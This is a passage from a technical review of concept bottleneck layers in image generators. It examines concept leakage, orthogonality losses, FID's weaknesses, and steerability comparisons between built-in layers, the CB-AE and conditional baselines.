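Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) found in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that separate training does not stop leakage completely either. They trained a network to predict two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", on handwritten digits that included no 4s or 5s. The correct answer was always no, so the concepts contained no information about the remaining digits. A second network nevertheless used the first network's two predicted probabilities to tell odd digits from even ones with 69 per cent accuracy, compared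 with 50 per cent for guessing. The probabilities depend on how far each image lies from the first network's boundary between "yes" and "no", and this distance differs from digit to digit.

In another experiment, closer to a generator's concept layer, Mahinpei and colleagues created data with three independent yes/no properties and a class that depended on all three, but labelled only two of the properties. A network given the true values of the two labelled properties predicted the class with an AUC of 0.875, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A bottleneck with one unit for each labelled property reached 0.999, because the units also carried information about the third property. Either unit alone predicted that property with an AUC of about 0.75.

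Mahinpei and colleagues then added an unlabelled unit to represent the third property. The unit did not do so reliably, and it sometimes carried information about the two named properties. The unsupervised embedding in a generator is likewise spare capacity, added in the hope that it will hold the unnamed information and keep it out of the named concepts.

The vector pairs that Ismail and colleagues adopted may make leakage worse, since a vector can hold more information than a single number. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares several classifier designs on concept-task leakage and interconcept leakage. The first is the extra information about the class in a concept's prediction, beyond what the true label would give. The second is the same kind of excess between concepts, when the prediction for one reveals more about another than the true labels would. The concept embedding model scored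 0.098 on the first and 0.024 on the second, about twice the plain bottleneck's 0.052 and 0.012. These figures come from a single training run of each design.

Leakage is easy to miss because it need not reduce accuracy, as *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out, and may even increase it. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, argue that bottleneck classifiers often perform much worse than ordinary networks once researchers control for leakage. Leakage might also improve image quality in generators, if the vector for "smiling" also carries details of the hair.

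Leakage is harder to define in a generator. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines it as accuracy beyond the best that the true concepts allow, but exempts models with side channels, which can legitimately exceed that limit. This would exempt nearly every image generator with a concept layer. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) instead treats the side channel as a representation that may itself leak, which is more useful here. It suggests a simple test for a generator: train a small classifier to predict "smiling" from the unsupervised embedding alone. If the classifier does better than guessing, the embedding contains information about the smile. Neither Ismail and colleagues nor Kulkarni and colleagues report such a test.

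Some newer methods for classifiers directly penalise the information in the concept layer. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) penalises what the layer retains about the input while preserving what is needed to predict the class. This suits a classifier, which can discard most of the picture, but a generator has to produce the whole picture. The version by Almudévar and colleagues looks easier to adapt, because it restricts each part of the layer to information about its own concept. A generator could apply that penalty to the named concepts and let the unsupervised embedding carry the rest.

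### Why a right angle does not separate information

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes the orthogonality loss as encouraging the unsupervised embedding to encode information distinct from the named concepts. But orthogonal embeddings can still share information, and can share more of it than the earlier example of two vector lengths suggested.

Take any vector (a, b) and rotate it by 90 degrees to get (−b, a). The cosine similarity of the two is zero, because

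a·(−b) + b·a = 0

The second vector is nevertheless a rotated copy of the first, so rotating it back recovers the original. In the earlier example, the mixture for "smiling" was (0.8, 2.6) before the intervention. If the unsupervised embedding were (−2.6, 0.8), the orthogonality loss would be zero. If a user then raises "smiling" to 0.9, the mixture changes to (3.6, 1.2), but the embedding remains (−2.6, 0.8), so the later layers can still recover the old mixture and draw the solemn face.

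The same trick works for a full list of concepts. With eight concepts and vectors of 16 numbers, a network could put the named concepts only in the first eight positions and the unsupervised embedding only in the last eight. Every cosine similarity would then be zero whatever the values, and the embedding could still contain all eight original probabilities.

The loss can also penalise an embedding that duplicates nothing. An embedding fixed at (0.8, 2.6) for every face would carry no information, but it would receive the maximum penalty for any face whose mixture points in the same direction.

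Mahinpei and colleagues observed a similar failure in practice with concept whitening, a training method that makes the parts of a layer uncorrelated. They trained a classifier with the concepts "is the number 1" and "is the number 2", and left further dimensions unlabelled for a third concept, "is the number 3". The layer passed the method's own purity tests, but the researchers could still predict all three concepts from any of its dimensions. Correlation across many images differs from the angle between two vectors, but in both cases training removes one simple relation and leaves others in place.

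The orthogonality loss still added 5.7 percentage points to the GAN's steerability, so training does not always find such a solution. But a low orthogonality loss is not evidence that the unsupervised embedding contains none of the named concepts.

### Where the rest of a CoCo-Bot face comes from

An alternative is to omit the unsupervised embedding. Kim and colleagues claim that CoCo-Bot transmits all information through its eight explicit concepts. But eight yes/no concepts cannot specify a face, so the remaining details must come from another source.

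Part of what passes around the concepts comes from the random starting latent. CoCo-Bot's printed update rule adds no noise after the start, so once the user has chosen the concepts, the starting latent determines which face appears. If two faces share the same eight concepts, any difference between them comes from that latent, and no concept describes it.

The energy networks and the frozen generator add information that the eight named concepts do not cover. Each energy network receives the whole latent, and the score-matching loss trains the networks together to recognise realistic latents, so they must learn a great deal about faces beyond those concepts. The synthesis network then turns the resulting latent into skin, hair and background, using weights that StyleGAN2 learned without any concepts.

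Unlike the CB-AE, CoCo-Bot has no separate slot for unnamed information. That information is still there, but a user can no longer identify which numbers hold it. Kim and colleagues report no evidence of leakage from uninterpretable channels, but they base this on example images. A more direct test would compare how much the face changes when only the noise varies with how much it changes when only the concepts vary.

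CoCo-Bot's concept accuracy of 75.7 per cent does not settle the matter either. Kim and colleagues measure how often the finished image matches the intended concepts, whereas Kulkarni and colleagues measure how often the concepts predicted by the layer match the image. This may be why the CB-AE scores 74.4 per cent in the CoCo-Bot paper and 86.0 per cent in its own, although both use StyleGAN2 and CelebA-HQ. Kim and colleagues credit CoCo-Bot's 1.3-point lead over the CB-AE to the removal of the unsupervised embedding, but they changed most of the method at the same time.

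### How often the readings are right

Koh and colleagues could check their classifiers' concepts against each photograph's labels. Generated faces have no labels, so Kulkarni and colleagues compared their concept readings with the predictions of separate classifiers, using 5,000 images per setting. One of their generators, Progressive GAN, is an older design that trains at gradually increasing resolution.

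| Images | Generator | CB-AE | Concept controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, 64×64 | GAN | 86.6% | 87.7% |
| CelebA, 64×64 | Progressive GAN | 87.9% | 90.0% |
| CelebA, 64×64 | DDPM | 85.0% | 85.1% |
| CelebA-HQ, 256×256 | DDPM | 89.8% | 89.8% |
| CelebA-HQ, 256×256 | StyleGAN2 | 86.0% | 83.6% |
| CelebA-HQ, 256×256 | Progressive GAN | 82.7% | 83.9% |
| CUB, 64×64 | DDPM | 72.4% | 72.9% |
| CUB, 64×64 | GAN | 74.4% | 75.6% |
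| CUB, 256×256 | StyleGAN2 | 81.3% | 81.1% |

The lists contain the most balanced concepts, so guessing would be right about half the time or somewhat more. The readings for faces are clearly informative. The readings for small pictures of birds are wrong about a quarter of the time.

The last column matters most for explanation. The concept controller's readings play no part in producing an unedited image, yet they are at least as accurate as the CB-AE's in seven of the nine settings. Concept accuracy therefore doesn't show whether a value helps produce the image or merely accompanies it.

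Kulkarni and colleagues also asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online task marketplace, to pick out the images that showed a given concept. Three people judged each set of ten images, with about 100 images per concept and method. People agreed with 86.4 per cent of the CB-AE's readings for "smiling" and 94.1 per cent of those for "male" or "female", while the classifiers agreed with 92.4 and 100 per cent. For the controller, people agreed with 80.4 and 96.3 per cent, and the classifiers with 89.5 and 97.0 per cent.

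People agreed less often than the classifiers did in all four comparisons, by up to 9 points, so the figures in the table may be somewhat too high. Kulkarni and colleagues chose these two concepts because they are easy to recognise, and agreement would probably be lower for "attractive" or "high cheekbones".

A model can also predict a concept correctly without having learned it. *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept Based Models* (2023) reports that a model trained on highly correlated concepts may learn only one and use it to predict the other. A face model could do this with heavy makeup and lipstick. It would score well on both when they appear together, but fail when a user asked for lipstick without heavy makeup.

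Margeloiu and colleagues looked for such shortcuts with saliency maps, which mark the parts of a picture that influence a prediction. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and those for "leg color" missed the leg. Sawada and Nakamura dispute that concept bottlenecks in general have this problem. Their maps for driving scenes marked sensible regions when the concepts came from an object-detection network, but not when they came from Inception-v3, an image-classification network. Margeloiu and colleagues suspect that existing saliency methods may not suit concept bottlenecks, so the maps are weak evidence for either side.

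### Why a high probability does not mean a large influence

Ismail and colleagues make the stronger claim that a concept's probability measures its importance, so that the generator relied most on the concepts with the highest probabilities. In their figures, the three most probable concepts for each sample match what the picture shows.

But a low probability can matter just as much. If "smiling" is at 0.02, the layer outputs almost pure w⁻, the "absent" vector, and this may shape a solemn mouth as strongly as w⁺ would shape a smile. The probability indicates which state the layer has chosen. How much the choice matters depends on the difference between the two vectors, because changing the probability by Δ changes the mixture by

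Δ · (w⁺ − w⁻)

In the running example, raising "smiling" from 0.2 to 0.9 changes the mixture by 0.7·(4, −2) = (2.8, −1.4), and the effect on the face depends on the later layers. If w⁺ and w⁻ were identical, changing the probability would have no effect. The layer could still predict the smile perfectly, because it computes the probability from the two vectors together, and both could contain the information. Neither the concept loss nor the orthogonality loss prevents this, so accurate predictions don't prove that the concept probability influences the image, even when the concept layer is part of the generator.

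The direct way to test a concept's influence is to change it, and Ismail and colleagues ran one small check of this kind to support their claim about importance. They generated 50 random samples, changed two concepts, and judged by eye whether the images reflected the change. Correspondence was 87 per cent for a VAE on CelebA, using "male" and "smiling", and 96 per cent for a diffusion model on Color-MNIST, using one digit and one colour.

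This is better evidence than agreement alone, but the numbers are hard to interpret. With 50 images, 87 per cent would be 43.5 images. The figure would fit 100 judgments, one for each concept in each image, although Ismail and colleagues do not describe the count. It is also far higher than their steerability results for a VAE on the same faces, where interventions produced "male" 14.3 per cent of the time and "smiling" 19.4 per cent. Steerability counts only images that lack the concept, whereas a random sample includes faces that already have it, which could explain part of the gap. But even if half of the 50 faces already matched the request, success rates like these would give a correspondence of only about 58 per cent. The rest of the gap may come from judging by eye, especially if the judges knew which concepts had changed.

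### Debugging with corrupted labels

Ismail and colleagues also propose using the layer to find faults. In one experiment, they trained generators on true concept labels and on random ones. With random labels, the layer's accuracy on held-out images never rose above chance. In another, they corrupted only the label for "red" on Color-MNIST. The model learned "green" normally, but a histogram of its probabilities over many generated digits showed that it had failed to capture "red".

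These tests show that the layer does not produce convincing readings for a concept whose labels are meaningless. A probe on the generator's activations or an ordinary classifier trained on the labels would probably reveal the same fault. Random labels are also an extreme case, and the experiments do not show whether the method would detect a label that is wrong for one image in ten, or a concept that the layer predicts well but the generator ignores.

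The last experiment used more realistic faults. Ismail and colleagues trained a diffusion model with four concepts: "empty", "cup", and the styles of the painters Thomas Kinkade and Van Gogh. In the training data, they swapped the two painters' labels and added about a thousand pictures of full cups labelled "empty". When they intervened on the Kinkade concept, the model produced a picture in the style of Van Gogh, and when they intervened on "empty", it produced a cup with something in it. Because the pictures didn't match the layer's values, the researchers could tell which labels to check in the training data.

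This layer matched its training labels, so an accuracy score based on those labels would not have revealed the fault. Only someone who could tell the two painters apart could see it. A conditional generator trained on the same labels would presumably have made the same swap, so this part of the diagnosis does not need a concept layer. Ismail and colleagues had also planted the faults themselves, and they did not test whether someone unaware of them would find them sooner with the layer than without it.

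## How image quality is measured with and without the layer

Researchers rely almost entirely on the Fréchet inception distance (FID) to judge whether a concept layer harms image quality. In the published comparisons, adding a layer changes FID by 0.1 to almost 2. Whether such changes matter depends on what FID measures, how many images are used to compute it, and how much it would vary without any layer.

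### What FID computes

FID doesn't compare pictures pixel by pixel. It first passes every image through Inception-V3, an image-classification network, and records the activations near the network's output. *Critic-Guided Reinforcement Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion* (2026), which uses FID to check a method for removing concepts, takes 2,048 numbers per image from this layer. FID then summarises each set of images by the average of these features, μ, and their covariance matrix, Σ, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. With r for the real images and g for the generated ones,

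FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_rΣ_g)^½)

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first term grows when the generated images differ from the real ones on average, and the second grows when the generated images vary too little, too much or in different ways from the real ones.

With a single feature, the covariance matrix is just the variance, σ², and the formula becomes

FID = (μ_r − μ_g)² + (σ_r − σ_g)²

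Suppose the feature is brightness, and real photographs average 5 with a standard deviation of 2, while generated ones average 6 with a standard deviation of 1. The FID is (5 − 6)² + (2 − 1)² = 2. A generator that produced the same picture every time, with a brightness of 5, would have the right average but no variation, and its FID would be 0 + 4 = 4. A high FID can therefore mean unrealistic pictures, too little variety or both.

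### What FID leaves out

FID compares two sets of images, so it can't score a single image. If a concept layer replaced every face with a different but equally realistic one, the FID would hardly change, even though someone adding the layer to a finished generator would probably want to keep the same faces.

FID also compares only the averages and covariances of the features. Suppose a feature is −1 in half of the photographs and +1 in the other half, so its average is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. A generator whose values follow a bell curve with the same average and standard deviation would get a perfect FID of 0, although about two thirds of its pictures would have values between −1 and +1, which no photograph has.

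Rare groups have little effect on FID. Suppose 2 per cent of the people in the photographs wear hats, and a feature averages 3 for them and 0 for everyone else, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group. A generator that never draws a hat but is otherwise perfect would have an FID of about 0.011 on this feature. A generator that draws the right number of hats but shifts the feature by 0.1 in every picture would have almost the same FID, 0.010.

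Small samples raise FID. Even two random samples from the same collection have slightly different averages, and FID squares the differences, so they add up instead of cancelling out. For one feature with variance σ², the squared error in the average of n images is typically σ²/n. Estimating the covariance matrix, which has about 2.1 million distinct entries, adds further error. The total bias is roughly inversely proportional to the number of images, so it is about eight times as large with the 5,000 generated images that Kim and colleagues use as with the 40,000 that Ismail and colleagues use. FIDs based on different numbers of images are therefore not comparable, even for the same generator.

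The features are another weakness. Inception-V3 dates from 2015 and was trained to sort photographs into categories such as dog breeds and household objects, not to judge whether a set of teeth looks right. It also requires 299×299-pixel images, so the software has to enlarge a 64×64 face to more than 20 times as many pixels.

### Newer measures

Several newer measures address these weaknesses. The kernel inception distance (KID) keeps the Inception features but compares individual pairs of images instead of averages and covariances, and its standard estimate has no sample-size bias. Precision and recall separate the two faults that FID combines. Precision is the share of generated images that lie close to real ones in the feature space, and recall is the share of real images that lie close to generated ones. Other measures, such as CMMD and FD-DINOv2, replace Inception. CMMD makes pairwise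 comparisons on CLIP features, and FD-DINOv2 applies the FID formula to features from DINOv2, a network trained on images without labels.

Ismail, Kulkarni, Kim and their colleagues all rely on FID to compare image quality. A related paper, *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (2025), adds perceptual path length, which measures how much a picture changes when its latent moves a small step. It reports an FID of 8.11 and a path length of 30.9 on photographs of birds and other animals. Path length would suit concept layers well, because a user who gradually raises "smiling" from 0.2 to 0.9 would expect the face to change gradually.

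Text-to-image models also need to be tested on how well their images match the prompt, because a realistic image may not match it. *FlowErase-RL* (2026), which removes concepts from such models, generates 30,000 images from captions in MS-COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. It reports the FID between these images and real ones from the same collection, along with a CLIP score, the cosine similarity between CLIP's encodings of an image and its caption. A concept layer in a large text-to-image model would need to be evaluated with both measures.

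### FID with the built-in layer

Ismail and colleagues trained each type of generator with and without the concept layer, keeping the resolution, data preparation and architecture otherwise the same. They then compared 40,000 random images from each model with the training photographs.

| Photographs | Generator | FID without the layer | FID with the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, 64×64 | StyleGAN2 | 9.0 | 9.1 |
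| CelebA, 64×64 | Diffusion model | 9.1 | 9.3 |
| CelebA, 64×64 | VAE | 8.4 | 8.2 |
| CUB, 128×128 | StyleGAN2 | 16.4 | 16.7 |

No change is larger than 0.3, a good result for the built-in layer. By contrast, removing the unsupervised embedding raised a GAN's FID to 44.1, so FID does respond when a layer discards too much information.

The researchers reported no error bars for the FIDs, although they repeated their steerability experiments three times and reported the spread. Training starts from random weights and uses the photographs in a random order, so two runs of the same generator will differ in FID. The VAE's improvement of 0.2 may be real, since labels can help a generator, but it may equally be variation between runs. The table is therefore good evidence that the layer doesn't greatly reduce quality, but weak evidence about whether it reduces quality slightly.

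It also leaves out the plain GAN, which responded better than the diffusion model and the VAE when the researchers changed one concept at a time, so readers can't tell how much image quality, if any, the plain GAN lost with the layer. StyleGAN2 has FIDs but no steerability score. The FIDs also don't cover edited images, so the table wouldn't show whether the layer damaged a face whenever someone changed "smiling".

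The claim about FFHQ portraits at 1024×1024 pixels has less support because, as with the LAION model, the evidence is a selection of sample pictures. These show that the generator can produce good images, but not how often it does or whether a generator without the layer would do better.

#### Can a VAE beat StyleGAN2?

The VAE's FID is surprisingly low, at 8.4 without the layer and 8.2 with it, both lower than StyleGAN2's on the same faces. Ordinary VAEs tend to produce blurred pictures, because when the latent doesn't specify exactly where a strand of hair lies, the decoder can reduce its error by averaging the possibilities. Published FIDs for ordinary VAEs on CelebA at 64×64 pixels are mostly around 40 to 60. Elaborate VAEs with many layers of latents have done much better, but the model in the paper appears to be an ordinary one with a single latent.

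The result could come from an unusually strong VAE, a difference in how the researchers computed the score, or an error. If the same problem affected both VAE scores, the difference between them might still be meaningful, but relying on it would be unwise. The two StyleGAN2 comparisons and the diffusion model are better evidence that the built-in layer does little harm.

### FID with a layer added to a frozen generator

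Kulkarni and colleagues measured a larger loss of image quality. They added the CB-AE and, separately, the concept controller to a StyleGAN2 trained on CelebA-HQ at 256×256 pixels.

| Source of the images | FID |
|---|---|
| Original generator | 7.66 |
| CB-AE, no edit | 9.52 |
| CB-AE, edited by swapping logits | 9.65 |
| CB-AE, edited by searching for a change to the latent | 7.67 |
| Concept controller, edited by the same search | 7.65 |

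Sending the latent through the CB-AE raised the FID by 1.86, or 24 per cent, even without any concept edits. Swapping logits to edit a concept added only another 0.13. Most of the drop in image quality comes from reconstruction, because the compressed concept vector loses some of the detail in the latent.

The last two scores stay close to the original generator's because the search bypasses the decoder and changes the latent only slightly, so the generator still receives almost exactly what it was trained on. The controller's score is 0.01 lower than the original, which is far too small a difference to count as an improvement.

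These scores show a trade-off between image quality and explanation, and no method in the table offers both on this generator. Passing the image through the concept vector, as the CB-AE does, raises the FID by about a quarter. The FID stays the same if the search leaves out the decoder, but the concept values then no longer help to produce the image.

Editing images can worsen their FID score without making them less realistic, because FID also compares the mix of faces. Suppose a feature is 1 for a smiling face and 0 for a solemn one, and half of the real people smile. The feature's average and standard deviation in the real images are both 0.5. If an intervention makes every generated face smile, the average becomes 1 and the standard deviation 0, so the FID on this feature is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, even if every picture is flawless.

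Conversely, an intervention that changes almost nothing will leave the FID almost unchanged, even if it is of little use to the person editing the face. The search succeeded in about half of the attempts, so the score of 7.67 can't come only from edits that did nothing. But a fair comparison between swapping and searching would set both to the same success rate before comparing the images.

### Comparisons between papers

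Kulkarni and colleagues' results table places their CelebA-HQ scores next to scores published for CelebA at 64×64 pixels, the setting that Ismail and colleagues used. The FIDs of 9.52 and 9.1 do not establish that the two layers produce images of nearly equal quality, because their image sizes differ and each FID measures the distance to a different set of photographs. A CelebA-HQ image has 16 times as many pixels as a 64×64 one, with much more detail to get right.

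Comparing each generator with its own version without the layer makes more sense. The built-in layer raised StyleGAN2's FID by 0.1, or about 1 per cent, and the CB-AE raised it by 24 per cent. This favours the built-in layer, which is plausible because the rest of the generator learns to work with it. But the two percentages come from different photographs and resolutions, so they are better evidence for the direction of the difference than for its size.

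Kim and colleagues made a closer comparison between CoCo-Bot, their energy-based method, and the CB-AE. They ran the CB-AE themselves on CelebA-HQ and generated 5,000 images with each method from the same random seeds. CoCo-Bot's FID was 9.74 and the CB-AE's was 9.77. They reasonably call the quality comparable, since a difference of 0.03 without error bars is no evidence that either method produces better pictures.

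The rerun also differs from the original results for the CB-AE. Concept accuracy is 74.38 per cent in the rerun and 86.04 per cent in the original. The different definitions may explain part of this gap, but a weaker copy of the CB-AE would also lower the accuracy. The FIDs are closer, at 9.77 and 9.52, and the sample size might explain the difference between them.

Using the same seeds for both methods can still produce different faces, because the CB-AE starts from a latent that StyleGAN2's mapping network has already produced, while CoCo-Bot starts from random noise in that latent space and moves it step by step. Kim and colleagues also give no FID for StyleGAN2 without either method, so their table compares two concept layers but does not show how much CoCo-Bot affects image quality.

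The same researchers have also reported a much lower FID for CoCo-Bot on CelebA-HQ, 6.47 instead of 9.74. On CUB, they reported 5.37 against the CB-AE's 8.37. The CB-AE's score and both concept accuracies on CelebA-HQ stayed the same. A change to the method that cut FID by a third would probably have changed the accuracy too, so the difference may come from how they computed the score. The 6.47 is also better than the 7.66 that Kulkarni and colleagues measured for StyleGAN2 alone. Neither CelebA-HQ figure is a safe basis for ranking CoCo-Bot until someone measures all three versions together.

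### A fair test of image quality

A fair test would use the same base generator, the same set of photographs and the same number of images for every version. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) offer a useful example in *Interpretable but Fragile*, although they tested classifiers. They used a CB-AE on a StyleGAN that generates birds to make controlled changes to images, then checked whether an ordinary classifier or a concept bottleneck classifier changed its prediction more often. They gave both classifiers the same images, in five random subsets of 200, and analysed the differences within each subset.

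The concept bottleneck changed its answer more often at every strength of change tested, but after correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference for swapping five concepts remained statistically significant. The design is also limited because the five subsets could overlap and all came from the same trained models.

Zhang and colleagues also treat the CB-AE's reconstruction as equal to the generator's original picture. This is only approximately true, since the FID on faces is 9.52 with the CB-AE and 7.66 without it. An experiment that uses a concept layer as a tool should therefore also check how the layer affects the pictures.

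A paired test is easy when the generator is frozen. The tester generates each face twice from the same noise, once with the layer and once without. The tester could then use LPIPS to measure how visible the difference is, and a face-recognition network to check whether the person is still the same. The results should include the worst cases as well as the average, because a layer that ruins 5 faces in 100 and doesn't change the others can have a small average difference.

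This pairing does not work for a built-in layer, because retraining changes which face each list of random numbers produces. The tester has to train several generators of each kind instead. Suppose the FID varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.2, and there are five runs with the layer and five without. The standard error of the difference is

0.2 · √(1/5 + 1/5) ≈ 0.13

A measured increase of 0.1 would then be smaller than its standard error, and the 95 per cent confidence interval would extend about 0.3 in either direction. So ten training runs would barely be enough to detect the largest change that Ismail and colleagues found. A third group of generators, with the layer but no concept loss, would show whether any change comes from the concepts or from the extra weights.

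Edited images need their own reference photographs. After an intervention on "smiling", the tester should compare the edited faces with photographs of smiling faces, so that the larger number of smiles does not count as a loss of quality. Two methods should also be compared at the same success rate. If one method produces a smile in half of its attempts and the other in a fifth, the second may have the lower FID only because it leaves more faces unchanged.

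Results for subgroups would show whether a layer damages or drops unusual images. FID suits this poorly because the groups are small. Among 5,000 faces, a group that makes up 2 per cent has only 100 images, far too few to estimate the covariance of 2,048 features. KID would be a better choice, and the tester can count some details directly. For example, the tester could use a classifier to find the original faces with sunglasses and check how many still have them after passing through the CB-AE. Sunglasses are not a named concept in that model, so the unsupervised embedding has to preserve them.

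A tester can also look for unexpected losses. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) measures how strongly each concept appears in real images and in generated ones. It calls a concept suppressed if the difference falls below a lower limit and exaggerated if it rises above an upper one. The same calculation could compare a generator with and without its concept layer, and might show, for instance, that the layer had made hats or older faces rarer.

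People should judge some of the pictures as well. In their user study, Kulkarni and colleagues checked only whether people agreed with the concept readings and the edits. Showing people unlabeled versions of the same face with and without the layer, side by side in random order, would test more directly whether the layer makes the images look worse.

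## How control is measured and how much the layer gives

Ismail and colleagues measured how often setting a concept produces the intended change, such as how often the face smiles after a user sets "smiling" to 0.9. They called this test steerability, and Kulkarni and colleagues adopted it with some changes. Concept layers usually beat the other methods in these papers, although many interventions still fail.

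### The steerability test

To test control of "smiling", Ismail and colleagues use a classifier trained on labelled photographs. They generate images from random latents and keep a latent only if the classifier gives its image a smile probability below 0.5. When they have 1,000 such latents, they switch "smiling" on, generate the images again and count how many now score above 0.5. If 256 do, steerability is 25.6 per cent. The published scores are averages over all the concepts tested.

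The test set contains only faces that the classifier labelled as not smiling, so a method that changes nothing scores zero.

The result depends heavily on the classifier. Ismail and colleagues report at least 98 per cent accuracy on held-out photographs for every concept. This is surprisingly high, because published classifiers usually match CelebA's labels for "attractive" and "wavy hair" only 80 to 90 per cent of the time.

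Kulkarni and colleagues use 5,000 latents per concept in their main test and a large vision transformer as the classifier. They test switching each concept both on and off, so eight concepts give 16 targets, including "not smiling" and "female". Ismail and colleagues only switch concepts on, so the two papers' averages cover different tasks.

### The built-in layer against conditional generators

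Ismail and colleagues compared their layer with generators that receive the concepts as an input. They used a conditional GAN (CGAN), an ACGAN, which also trains its discriminator to recognise the concepts, and a conditional VAE (CVAE). For diffusion models, they used classifier-free guidance and classifier guidance, which steers each denoising step with a classifier's gradient.

| Method | CUB, 10 concepts | CelebA, 8 concepts | CelebA, 40 concepts |
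|---|---|---|---|
| CGAN | 5.4% | 8.7% | 2.9% |
| ACGAN | 18.5% | 9.2% | 1.2% |
| GAN with concept layer | 21.3% | 25.6% | 23.1% |
| Classifier-free guidance | 2.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% |
| Classifier guidance | 2.1% | 6.8% | 5.4% |
| Diffusion model with concept layer | 14.8% | 13.8% | 12.6% |
| CVAE | 1.2% | 5.9% | 5.3% |
| VAE with concept layer | 10.7% | 16.3% | 15.5% |

The concept layer has the best average for every type of generator and every list of concepts. Its lead over the ACGAN ranges from 2.8 percentage points on birds to almost 22 points on faces with 40 concepts. As the list grew, the two conditional GANs became dramatically worse but the CVAE's score hardly changed, although Ismail and colleagues report this decline for conditional models generally.

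Steering with the layer did not beat every baseline on every concept, although the abstract also states that it "outperforms all baselines". The ACGAN was better at opening the mouth (13.5 per cent against 8.2) and slightly better at raising the cheekbones (11.8 against 9.8). Much of the layer's lead comes from "male", where it succeeded 53.7 per cent of the time and the ACGAN 9.3 per cent. On the other four concepts with published GAN results, the layer averages 18.6 per cent and the ACGAN 12.0.

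The ACGAN also overtook the layer when the researchers set four or five concepts at once:

| Concepts set at once | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CGAN | 7.6% | 11.3% | 18.1% | 26.9% | 35.7% |
| ACGAN | 7.5% | 13.1% | 25.0% | 40.6% | 55.0% |
| GAN with concept layer | 29.3% | 30.0% | 31.0% | 32.9% | 36.0% |

With five concepts, even the plain CGAN was level with the layer. In diffusion models and VAEs, the layer stayed ahead throughout.

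These percentages are probably the average share of the requested concepts that the classifier found. They can't be the share of images that show every requested concept, because if each of five concepts appeared independently 30 per cent of the time, all five would appear in only 0.3⁵, or about 0.2 per cent, of images.

It's still odd that asking for more concepts at once works better. This may be because smiles, open mouths and raised cheekbones tend to occur together, so a request for all three resembles the training data more closely than a request for an open mouth on an otherwise solemn face. Or the count may include concepts the faces already had. Ismail and colleagues don't describe how they chose the latents for this test.

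### Why the conditional generators score so low

A conditional generator would score close to 100 per cent if its images always matched their labels, and zero if the labels had no effect. On the eight CelebA concepts, the conditional models scored between 5.9 and 9.2 per cent, so the labels had almost no effect on their images.

Other figures in the same paper suggest that these baselines were unusually weak. The GAN whose concept layer had no concept loss scored 11.0 per cent, so arbitrary changes to its latent worked slightly better than conditioning a CGAN or an ACGAN on the concept. InfoGAN, which in its standard form learns its control inputs without labels, averaged 7.2 per cent over the five concepts with individual results, compared with 7.0 per cent for the CGAN.

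The low scores for guidance are the hardest to explain, because guidance is a standard way to make diffusion models follow a label. At a low strength setting, a sampler starting from the same noise may well produce almost the same face. Ismail and colleagues do not report the strength they used or how they tuned it.

Weak tuning may therefore explain some of the concept layer's lead over guidance. The table gives stronger evidence that the concept layer can steer image generation than that it outperforms a well-tuned conditional model at steering.

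### Steering a frozen generator

Kulkarni and colleagues tested three ways to steer a frozen generator. With the CB-AE, they either swapped a concept's logits or searched for a small change to the latent. With the concept controller, which has no decoder, they used only the search.

| Images | Generator | Built-in layer | CB-AE, swap | CB-AE, search | Controller, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
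| CelebA, 64×64 | GAN | 25.6% | 47.3% | 61.1% | 51.1% |
| CelebA, 64×64 | Progressive GAN | – | 40.3% | 41.7% | 58.9% |
| CelebA, 64×64 | DDPM | 13.8% | 23.7% | 38.1% | 41.5% |
| CelebA-HQ, 256×256 | DDPM | – | 23.5% | 50.5% | 56.7% |
| CelebA-HQ, 256×256 | StyleGAN2 | – | 40.3% | 61.7% | 68.0% |
| CelebA-HQ, 256×256 | Progressive GAN | – | 29.3% | 32.1% | 47.3% |
| CUB, 64×64 | DDPM | 14.8% | 25.6% | 36.9% | 44.5% |
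| CUB, 64×64 | GAN | 21.3% | 20.9% | 46.0% | 48.9% |
| CUB, 256×256 | StyleGAN2 | – | 10.5% | 65.1% | 44.7% |

Swapping did worse than the search in every row, so it is the weakest of the three methods. It is also the only one that passes the edit through the concept vector.

The difference is clearest in the StyleGAN2 for birds. Swapping logits succeeded in only 10.5 per cent of attempts, while the search guided by the same encoder succeeded in 65.1 per cent. The encoder also identified the bird concepts correctly 81.3 per cent of the time, so it was evidently good enough, and the decoder must have responded poorly to edited concepts.

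The losses that rehearse interventions during training were meant to prevent this, but they raised the swap's steerability only from 38.7 to 40.3 per cent on the StyleGAN2 for faces when a supervised classifier supplied the labels. They helped much more with weaker labels. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* reports a similarly small gain of 2.9 per cent from its own steering loss.

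Increasing the number of concepts from 8 to 40 on the CelebA GAN lowered the swap's score only slightly, from 47.1 to 45.5 per cent, in a smaller test with 1,000 latents per concept. The controller's score fell from 47.3 to 36.9 per cent when the resolution of the Progressive GAN's images rose from 256×256 to 512×512 pixels.

The search also adds little time. Generating a batch of 64 faces with StyleGAN2 took 170 milliseconds, and a 10-step search added about 11 milliseconds. Ten steps worked about as well as the 50 used in the main experiments. Allowing larger changes to the latent raised steerability further but worsened the FID.

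### Is the CB-AE better than the built-in layer?

In the table, the CB-AE's score on the CelebA GAN is nearly double the built-in layer's. Kulkarni and colleagues report that they could not reproduce the built-in layer's results with the released code, so they copied its published scores. The two sets of scores therefore come from different trained generators, classifiers and sets of targets.

The difference in targets is easy to remove, because both papers give separate results for switching on the same five concepts in a GAN:

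| Concept | ACGAN | Built-in layer | CB-AE, swap | CB-AE, search | Controller, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
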